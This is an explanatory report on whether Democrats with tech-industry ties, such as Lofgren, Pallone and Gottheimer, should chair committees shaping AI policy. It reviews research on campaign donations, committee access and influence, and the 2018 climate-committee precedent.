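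Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the Science Committee, is the most important case because she could soon hold real power over AI policy and has drawn the most criticism. Sludge reported that she has received more money from the internet industry over her career than all but one current House Democrat. She represents part of Silicon Valley and has served since 1995. Such rankings usually include donations from companies' employees as well as their PACs, so a long-serving member from the San Jose area would rank high whatever her views.

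The January letter organized by the Revolving Door Project also mentions her financial interests in technology companies and cites a 2021 *New York Post* article about her daughter's job on Google's legal team. Its stronger evidence is her record of opposing major parts of her own party's antitrust effort against the largest platforms in 2021 and California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

That bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. In August 2024 Lofgren wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored existing ones, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. She argued that the science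 of AI safety was too young to support such mandates and that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models openly. She and seven other California Democrats in the House then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did.

Google also opposed the bill, but that does not show Lofgren opposed it for Google's sake. Some academic researchers made the same arguments, and many civil rights groups share her view that discrimination deserves more attention. Her case has weakened since the AI security incidents of 2026, which made it harder to call the dangers hypothetical. In October, Lofgren helped question AI companies about such incidents.

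Lofgren also wrote the Online Privacy Act with Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat. The bill would create a federal agency to enforce privacy rights and let individuals sue companies that violate them, which the industry has fought for years. The signers would probably object to her record on antitrust and SB 1047 but approve of her record on privacy. A Science chair has little to do with antitrust or privacy and a great deal to do with testing standards, so her views on whether testing is ready for legal mandates matter most.

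**Frank Pallone.** The case against Pallone is weaker. Burke's main complaint in The American Prospect (2025) is that Pallone introduced a 2022 privacy bill that would have replaced state data protection laws with a weaker national standard. California officials objected to the bill because it would have preempted many state laws. But it would also have limited what data companies could collect, banned discriminatory uses of data, required large companies to assess their algorithms for harm, and given individuals a limited right to sue. Most states had no comprehensive privacy law at the time, so their residents would have gained protection.

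The Energy and Commerce Committee, led by Pallone, approved the bill 53 to 2, but it never got a House floor vote. Three years later, Pallone led the committee's Democrats in opposing the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. He evidently accepts preemption when the federal law offers something substantial in return, but not when nothing would replace the state laws. Groups that oppose all preemption would still have reason to worry about him.

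**Josh Gottheimer.** Gottheimer has the largest personal stake. He used to work at Microsoft and still owns stock in it, worth "millions" according to the January letter and more than $40 million according to The Nation (2025). Members of Congress report their holdings in broad ranges, so an exact figure is impossible. His office has previously said that an outside manager handles his trades. That addresses the suspicion that he trades on inside knowledge, but he still gains if Microsoft does well.

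He also co-sponsored a bill with the Arkansas Republican French Hill that would create "AI Innovation Labs" at financial regulators. Firms could try out AI products there under looser rules and without the usual threat of enforcement. More than 60 advocacy groups expressed alarm. Supporters of such programs argue that regulators learn about new products by watching limited trials. He was open to preemption with carve-outs but rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June.

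**Ted Lieu.** Lieu's critics base their case mostly on his tone. The January letter notes that he warned against regulating AI too quickly and repeated the industry's argument that rules can hold back innovation. Burke adds that Lieu introduced legislation drafted by ChatGPT. That legislation, a 2023 resolution, called on Congress to pay attention to AI and make sure it developed safely, so it is odd evidence of closeness to the industry. That year Lieu also introduced a bill with Senator Markey to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control.

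When Jeffries announced the commission, Lieu promised "sensible guardrails", according to Zoe Lofgren's office. He later told the Miami Herald he agreed with Trahan that regulating AI is urgent, but said "you have to build a consensus". That could be an excuse for delay or a description of how Congress works, and the framework he promised by the end of the year should help show which.

**Valerie Foushee** is the hardest to classify because her biggest AI-linked supporter wants regulation. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent roughly $1.6 million to help her in this year's primary, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). She had been far behind her challenger, Nida Allam, in advertising, and the PAC's Anthropic-linked money closed most of the gap, The American Prospect reported. Another $250,000 came from a PAC with ties to the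 Democratic leadership.

Critics also point to Foushee's work on an "innovation agenda" for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of business-friendly House Democrats. Burke quotes the agenda's advice to "regulate incrementally" and notes that a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried spent almost $1 million to help her in 2022, before his conviction for fraud. Foushee answered the general charge during the primary, telling INDY Week that "no campaign contribution will ever affect my vote" and that she wanted to end *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that led to super PACs. She also accused Allam of benefiting from super PACs with technology money.

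Almost any politician would say that donations do not affect their votes, so Foushee's assurance is weak evidence. Her bill with Casar to tax large AI companies is better evidence, because those companies would have to pay if it passed.

### Other likely chairs

Some Democrats whom the critics have mostly left alone have the same kinds of ties. Maria Cantwell, the favorite to chair Senate Commerce, was an executive at the software company RealNetworks in the 1990s and represents the state where Amazon and Microsoft are based. A rule based on past employers or home-state companies would count against her, but she co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ban on state AI laws. Its removal was one of the industry's worst recent defeats in Congress.

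Ro Khanna, who represents another part of Silicon Valley, drew criticism in January when Jeffries made him the top Democrat on the House select committee on China. An unnamed advocate told Axios that his selection "could be a big win for Nvidia", which sells the chips at the center of the export dispute. Khanna's spokesperson replied that Khanna had worked with academics and labor leaders to make sure workers benefit from AI, and that technology leaders in his district had criticized him. Khanna and Nanette Barragán were among the seven Democrats who joined Lofgren in asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Barragán is now a co-chair of Steering, so an attempt to exclude Lofgren over that bill would go before a co-chair who also opposed it.

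Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has long wanted to break up the largest technology companies. In May she proposed taxes on AI companies and data centers, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026), and she has investigated how data centers affect household electricity bills. Seniority protects the lawmakers the groups distrust, but it also puts Warren in line to lead the Senate's questioning of Nvidia.

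## Whether industry ties change what chairs do, and how an exclusion rule would work

Keeping Big Tech allies from leading committees is worthwhile only if they would lead differently from other Democrats. Political scientists have looked for effects of industry ties for decades, mostly by studying campaign donations because, unlike friendships, they are on the public record. Three claims are easy to confuse: that donors seek out powerful committee members, that donations buy access, and that donations change decisions.

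The evidence that donors seek out committee members is strong. The evidence that donations help them get access is good but depends heavily on one experiment. The evidence that donations change members' decisions is mixed, though a recent study makes an effect more plausible. None of the main studies is about AI policy, or about ties such as a daughter's job or a former aide's lobbying.

### Donors follow committee seats

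A lawmaker from a banking city will probably receive money from banks and also want a seat on the banking committee, so comparing members who have the seat with members who don't proves little. The better studies follow the same lawmaker before and after a change of committee.

Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, measured how an industry's donations to a lawmaker changed when that lawmaker joined the committee overseeing it, compared with donations to colleagues who had not joined. Their data covered all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014, with more than 440,000 combinations of candidate and committee. In a 2016 draft based on a smaller sample, they estimated that joining the committee raised the industry's donations by about 25%. For insurance, which states regulate closely, the effect was more than three times the average, and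 for defense, which they don't, it was about zero. Donors from unrelated industries mostly did not react.

Even before joining a committee, future members received more money from the relevant industry than their colleagues did. So members whom an industry already funds more heavily tend to end up on its committee, and the seat then brings them more money.

Donors also favor the leaders who assign committee seats. In the same draft, gaining that power had a larger effect on a lawmaker's donations than joining a relevant committee. Seventeen leaders gained or lost the power while keeping the same post, and their donations tended to rise or fall with it, although 17 cases are too few to be conclusive. Technology companies would therefore have reason to give to Jeffries and Schumer even if they considered neither especially friendly.

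Congress shows a similar pattern. When a party loses many seats in an election, it also loses places on committees, and some of its members have to leave committees they wanted to stay on. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Justin Grimmer, 2014; final version 2016) uses these forced departures to study what donors want. Corporate PACs from the industries a committee regulated cut their donations to the departing members and gave to new members from the other party instead. Partisan donors gave the departing members more, presumably to help them win reelection.

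In *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior*, Teso (2025) tracked donations from 401,557 leaders of 14,807 American corporations between 1999 and 2018. Like their companies' PACs, these leaders gave more to a member of Congress who joined a committee that mattered to their company. Their donations rose by 11%, mainly because they gave more to the committee's most powerful members. But Teso estimates that the wish for influence accounted for only $20 million in donations over the period, about a quarter of what the LTF network raised for one election.

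These findings are a problem for any rule based on past donations. Republicans have just lost dozens of House seats, and many of their members will lose committee places in January. If donors behave as they did before, technology money will move to the Democrats who replace them, including some the industry has never supported, so a chair with no industry donors in December could have many by summer.

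Issue One's *The Price of Power Revisited* (2023) describes a "committee tax", the large sums that both parties expect members to raise in return for good committee posts. Chairs often get the money from corporations, unions and other groups with business before their committees. Jenkins, in *Paying to Play* (2021), found that when members give to the party, steering committees reward them with the seats they want. A chair's industry donations may therefore reflect the party's demands as much as the chair's own sympathies.

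### Donations and access

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group with about 3.5 million members, emailed 191 House offices to ask for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. Kalla and Broockman turned the request into a randomized experiment, described in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). None of the 191 representatives had yet cosponsored the bill. All belonged to the same party, probably the Democrats, since the emails told each office what the member's "base" wanted.

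In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend. A random third of the offices received an email describing these members as local campaign donors. The other offices received the same email, except that it described them as local constituents. Neither version mentioned anyone giving to that particular representative.

Of the 64 offices that knew the visitors were donors, 8 (12.5%) arranged a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of the other 127 (2.4%). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but with so few meetings its true size is uncertain. Donors were no more likely to get a meeting of some kind (52% did, compared with 57% of the others), but they met more senior people.

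The effect of such a small change of wording probably understates the access a major donor gets, because major donors often know the lawmaker personally. On the other hand, some offices may have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Even among offices that knew the group were donors, seven out of eight did not offer a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff.

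The experiment also doesn't show that the meetings achieved anything. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. Kalla and Broockman conclude that they can say little from their results about how donations affect legislation.

In a later experiment, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to city governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But governments are legally required to answer records requests, and clerks often do it, while a representative can choose whom to meet and has a campaign to pay for. Kalla and Broockman's experiment is therefore the better guide to how a committee chair would behave, although it would be more convincing if someone had repeated it in Congress with a larger sample and more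 than one issue.

### Do donations change decisions?

The best-known sceptics of the idea that donations buy policy are Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, who asked in 2003 why there is so little money in American politics. The federal government spends trillions of dollars, and its rules can decide whether a company succeeds or fails. If donations bought policy at anything near the recorded prices, companies would surely give far more. Yet they found that senior managers at blue-chip companies gave an average of about $7,500 in the 1997–98 election cycle, when the law allowed $25,000. More recently, Fouirnaies and Hall noted that about 95% of publicly traded American firms have never contributed to a political campaign.

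Ansolabehere and his colleagues also reviewed earlier research on whether donations influence votes in Congress. According to Kalla and Broockman's summary, more than three-quarters of it was inconclusive or pointed the opposite way. Donors give to lawmakers who already agree with them, so donations and votes go together even if the money changes nothing. When Ansolabehere and his colleagues followed individual legislators over time, the effect disappeared. Party, constituents and personal beliefs explained nearly all of how legislators voted. They concluded that most people donate for the same reasons they take part in politics in other ways, without expecting a return.

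This argument is strong for how members vote but weaker for what chairs do, because a chair's main power is to decide which bills never get a vote. Donors may also give most to lawmakers whose support is in doubt, which would hide a real effect of donations on votes.

Some researchers have therefore looked beyond votes. The University of Maryland's Pranav Goel and his colleagues compared PAC donations with House speeches from 1995 to 2018. Donations were a better predictor of what members talked about than home state or party, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Follow the Money to the House Floor*. Parmigiani, in *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior* (2025), found that members whose donations were more concentrated sponsored fewer bills and spoke less on the floor. Both results are correlations, so they don't show that donations changed members' behavior. A member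 who already cares about farming will talk about it and attract farmers' money.

The most persuasive recent evidence comes from the deaths of donors. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024; revised April 2026) identifies the 1,000 largest donors in each House election cycle from 2008 to 2018 and records 278 deaths among them. These deaths are useful to researchers because they end the relationship for reasons unrelated to the candidate's prospects or opinions.

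Candidates whose top donor died became 2.8 percentage points less likely to win later elections. Those who won voted more closely with their party and sponsored bills on a narrower range of subjects. While the donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. About three-quarters of those legislators stopped doing so after the donor died.

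That last figure is less striking than it seems, because legislators change the bills they sponsor from one Congress to the next anyway, and a provision can be relevant to a company without helping it. The range of subjects also narrowed only modestly, by about 8% of a standard deviation. Still, the study is good evidence that donors have some influence on what legislators do.

The size of a top donor's own gifts did not explain these effects. In a plain-language summary, Battaglini and colleagues argue that a prominent donor's support signals to others that a candidate is worth backing. After such a donor died, other people gave less to the candidate, and PACs and super PACs bought less advertising for the candidate. If this is how influence works, a $10,000 check from Amazon's PAC should worry the signers less than a well-connected executive who raises money from friends.

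Another study, *Either with Us or Against Us*, compares companies' donations and policy positions with votes in Congress. It finds that which party a company mostly funds matters more than which members it funds, and that legislators are less likely to vote for what a company wants if it mainly supports the other party. The technology billionaires mostly backed Republicans in 2026, so Democrats as a group may be less receptive to them next year, whoever the chairs are.

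The research makes it likely that major donors influence some of what lawmakers work on, but it does not establish that an ordinary corporate PAC donation has that influence. None of these studies compares how chairs with and without industry donors use their power over hearings, markups and subpoenas, which is the comparison the signers would most need.

### Three tests for one member

Any exclusion rule needs a test for who is too close to the industry. In a hypothetical case, a House Democrat is next in line to lead an AI committee. A large cloud computing company employs thousands of people in her district, and its PAC gave her $10,000. A super PAC funded by AI investors ran ads for her in the last primary, and she made no comment. She has also sponsored a bill requiring independent tests of advanced AI models and voted in committee against preemption.

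| Test | Her result | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes no corporate PAC money | Fails | Supporters of strict rules who accept routine PAC donations | Members who rely on executives and investors |
| Publicly rejects super PAC support | Fails | Members who ignore advertisements they never wanted | Industry allies in safe seats who don't need a super PAC |
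| Has voted for strong AI safeguards | Passes | Members who opposed a badly written bill | Members who vote well in public but would block bills as chair |

The test on corporate PAC money is the easiest to check but the worst at identifying Big Tech allies. It would exclude this member and, if it applied to party leaders, Jeffries and the other two top House Democrats.

The test is also easy to get around. A candidate who refuses corporate PAC money can still receive it through a leadership PAC, a fund that a politician uses to support colleagues. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that several Democratic candidates did so this year. Michael Beckel of Issue One defended the distinction, arguing that a company gets less access to a candidate when its money arrives through someone else, which fits the evidence on access. But a member could still pass the test while companies helped to pay for the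 campaign.

Refusing corporate PAC money has a drawback too, because members then have to spend more time courting individual donors, some of them rich people with interests of their own. One House Democrat told the news site NOTUS, in a story excerpted by Political Wire in August, that meetings with individual donors affected whether the member went to committee.

The super PAC test at least depends on something the member can control, since she can always issue a statement. But an AI super PAC could embarrass a critic by running ads in support of her and leaving her to explain them. The test also has to specify which super PACs count, as the pledges against LTF did. If it covered every group with AI money, including Public First, it would apply to some of the strongest supporters of regulation.

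Judging members by their record of decisions comes closest to what Demand Progress asked for, but Congress has voted on AI so rarely that there isn't much of a record. Even Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate version of the ban on state AI laws, eventually voted against it, and the House never voted on it separately. Anyone applying this test would have to weigh committee votes, sponsored bills, amendments and letters. It would be fairer to the invented member than the other two tests, but party leaders could easily apply it in ways that favor their friends.

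### The 2018 climate committee

House Democrats faced almost the same demand after they won the House in November 2018. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected, wanted a select committee to draft a Green New Deal, a plan to cut emissions to net zero by 2030. The Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists who had occupied Nancy Pelosi's office, insisted that the committee's members take no fossil fuel money. More than 40 House members signed on to the plan.

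Frank Pallone, who was about to chair Energy and Commerce, opposed it. Activists went to his office on November 16 and asked him to sign a pledge to refuse fossil fuel donations. Varshini Prakash, a co-founder of Sunrise, told Sludge (2018) that he repeatedly said no but said he might consider it later. Pallone argued that the industry's donations would not affect his committee's agenda, according to The Intercept (2019).

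In December Pelosi rejected the plan and chose Kathy Castor of Florida to lead a more limited committee. Asked about excluding members who took fossil fuel money, Castor said, "I don't think you can do that under the First Amendment, really." She soon called the remark "inartful". The First Amendment argument was weak, because denying members a committee seat does not stop them from accepting donations.

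Kotch (2018), in *Likely Head of Global Warming Committee Will Reject Fossil Fuel Donations*, reported that Castor then promised to refuse fossil fuel money herself, to "build confidence in her leadership", but did not require other members to do the same. Ocasio-Cortez compared putting fossil fuel money on a climate committee to "letting foxes in the henhouse".

The nine Democrats Pelosi appointed had received nearly $238,000 from the oil, gas and electricity industries in the 2018 election cycle, about $190,000 of it from electric utilities. *Select committee Dems still rely on fossil fuels* (Hiar, 2019) notes that not all of those utilities relied mainly on fossil fuels. Only one of the nine, Mike Levin, had signed the pledge. He now leads the panel considering term limits for the party's committee leaders.

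A promise about donations does not settle questions about a chair's investments. Castor and her husband sold a fund that invested mostly in utilities, but she had also disclosed buying more than $15,000 of stock in Berkshire Hathaway, which had rejected calls to give up its fossil fuel assets.

Pelosi later told *Rolling Stone* she would not bar members who took the money. At first she said she didn't think any of them had. She also said she wanted "the best possible people" and would not hold an old utility donation against anyone, according to HuffPost.

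Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico received the most money of anyone on the committee, about $113,000, most of it from utilities. He had voted with the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, 96% of the time. A ban on industry money would have excluded him, even though he would have passed a test based on his voting record.

The committee could not write legislation or issue subpoenas. The Hill's *Pelosi names Dems to new climate panel — but not AOC* attributes this weakness to objections from senior Democrats, including Pallone, who did not want a powerful rival. The activists lost on both the donation rule and the committee's powers, and won only Castor's promise about her own campaign.

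This is a discouraging precedent for the November signers. Pelosi could choose the Democratic members of a new select committee largely as she liked, and she still refused to impose a rule. Jeffries has much less control over who leads the standing committees, and the people he would have to exclude are more powerful. The signers have one advantage over Sunrise. They worded their request positively, so a leader can grant part of it without declaring any colleague's donations unacceptable.

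### Arguments for and against exclusion

Pelosi defended her appointments partly on the basis of expertise, saying she wanted people who cared about climate change and knew a lot about it. The same argument applies to AI, which is technical and changes quickly. Members who have worked in the industry or represent technology districts may notice when a witness is bluffing. But a member who loses a chair can still question witnesses and advise colleagues, and whoever gets the post can hire experts. The committee would lose more expertise if the rule kept such members off it altogether, and a rule of that kind is hard to defend.

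Some object that exclusion amounts to guilt by association. In 2019 Frank Maisano, who worked for the law firm Bracewell, called criticism of members' fossil fuel investments a "red herring" that activists used against reasonable lawmakers. Luján's voting record supports this objection. Supporters of exclusion can answer that nobody has a right to lead a committee, so a party doesn't need proof of wrongdoing before it chooses someone else. That is true, but a list of donors is still a poor test of whether a member will protect technology companies. Evidence that the member has done so should count for more.

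Luján defended himself partly by pointing to New Mexico's long history as an energy state, and a member from San Jose or Seattle could say something similar about technology. Constituents who work for an industry are entitled to a representative who understands it. But they don't elect committee chairs, whose decisions affect people in all 435 districts, including the 434 that had no say in that member's election.

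Passing over the most senior candidate could also weaken seniority, which would matter most to members who lack rich donors or powerful friends. Canes-Wrone (2025), in *Congressional Fundraising Dynamics and Their Implications for Problem-Solving*, lists the declining role of seniority in committee positions among the reasons fundraising has become so central to Congress. When seniority no longer decides who gets a post, candidates have more reason to raise money for the colleagues who will decide. An exclusion campaign could therefore strengthen the influence it is meant to reduce. The party could limit this risk by applying a clear standard first and then choosing the most senior member who meets it, because a vague standard would leave every chair open to contest.

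Technology companies also have a fair claim to be heard. They know how their systems work and will have to carry out whatever Congress requires, so a committee that heard only from critics would probably write worse rules. Dille reported that Chamber of Progress, the industry-funded trade group, wants the new Congress to consider people's access to the benefits of technology.

But exclusion would not stop companies from testifying, lobbying or answering questions. Haven expects them to direct their resources at the newly powerful Democrats, and warns that their lobbyists are skilled at presenting weak rules as reasonable compromise. The issue is how much of a chair's time the companies get. Kalla and Broockman point out that time spent with one group is unavailable to others, and parents' groups and civil rights organizations usually can't match what technology companies spend.

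### Recusal, disclosure and open hearings

Recusal works for a conflict involving one company, as with Schumer and the Comcast merger. A chair who owns shares in Microsoft could let a colleague run an investigation of Microsoft and still lead the committee on everything else. But a chair who stepped aside from every general AI bill could lead little of an AI committee's work.

Disclosure is a less drastic option, and much of it is already required. Candidates report donations, and members of Congress report their investments once a year and their stock trades periodically. But Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes growing spending by groups that do not reveal their funders, including through unregulated online advertising. Battaglini and colleagues also note that campaigns must name people who collect large sums from other donors only if those people are registered lobbyists.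 A technology investor who does the same can therefore remain unknown.

Meetings are even less visible. The best causal evidence on how chairs are likely to behave concerns access, so a chair could answer much of the suspicion by publishing a list of meetings with companies and advocacy groups. This would take little effort and wouldn't require the party to judge anyone's motives, but it wouldn't stop a chair from giving companies most of the meetings.

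Open hearings have a similar limit. They let the public see how a chair treats technology executives, but not why a hearing never took place. Only the choice of chair, or a rule that forces a chair to act, directly addresses inaction.

Another option is to leave the choice of chair alone and restrict what the chair may accept afterwards. The Center for American Progress has proposed barring members of Congress from raising money from the industries their committees oversee. The ban would cover money from companies, trade associations and unions, as well as owners, senior employees and lobbyists. The House and Senate ethics committees would decide which organizations fall under each committee. In 2018 Ro Khanna's spokesperson endorsed much the same principle and said members should also disclose their families' investments.

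This fits the research better than a check of past donations, because the largest increase in industry money may come after a member gets the post. It would also treat Lofgren, Pallone and any newcomer alike. But Energy and Commerce oversees so much of the economy that its members might have to refuse most business and union money while the party still expected them to raise large sums. Democrats could start with chairs alone and exempt them from the committee tax, so that they wouldn't have to raise as much.
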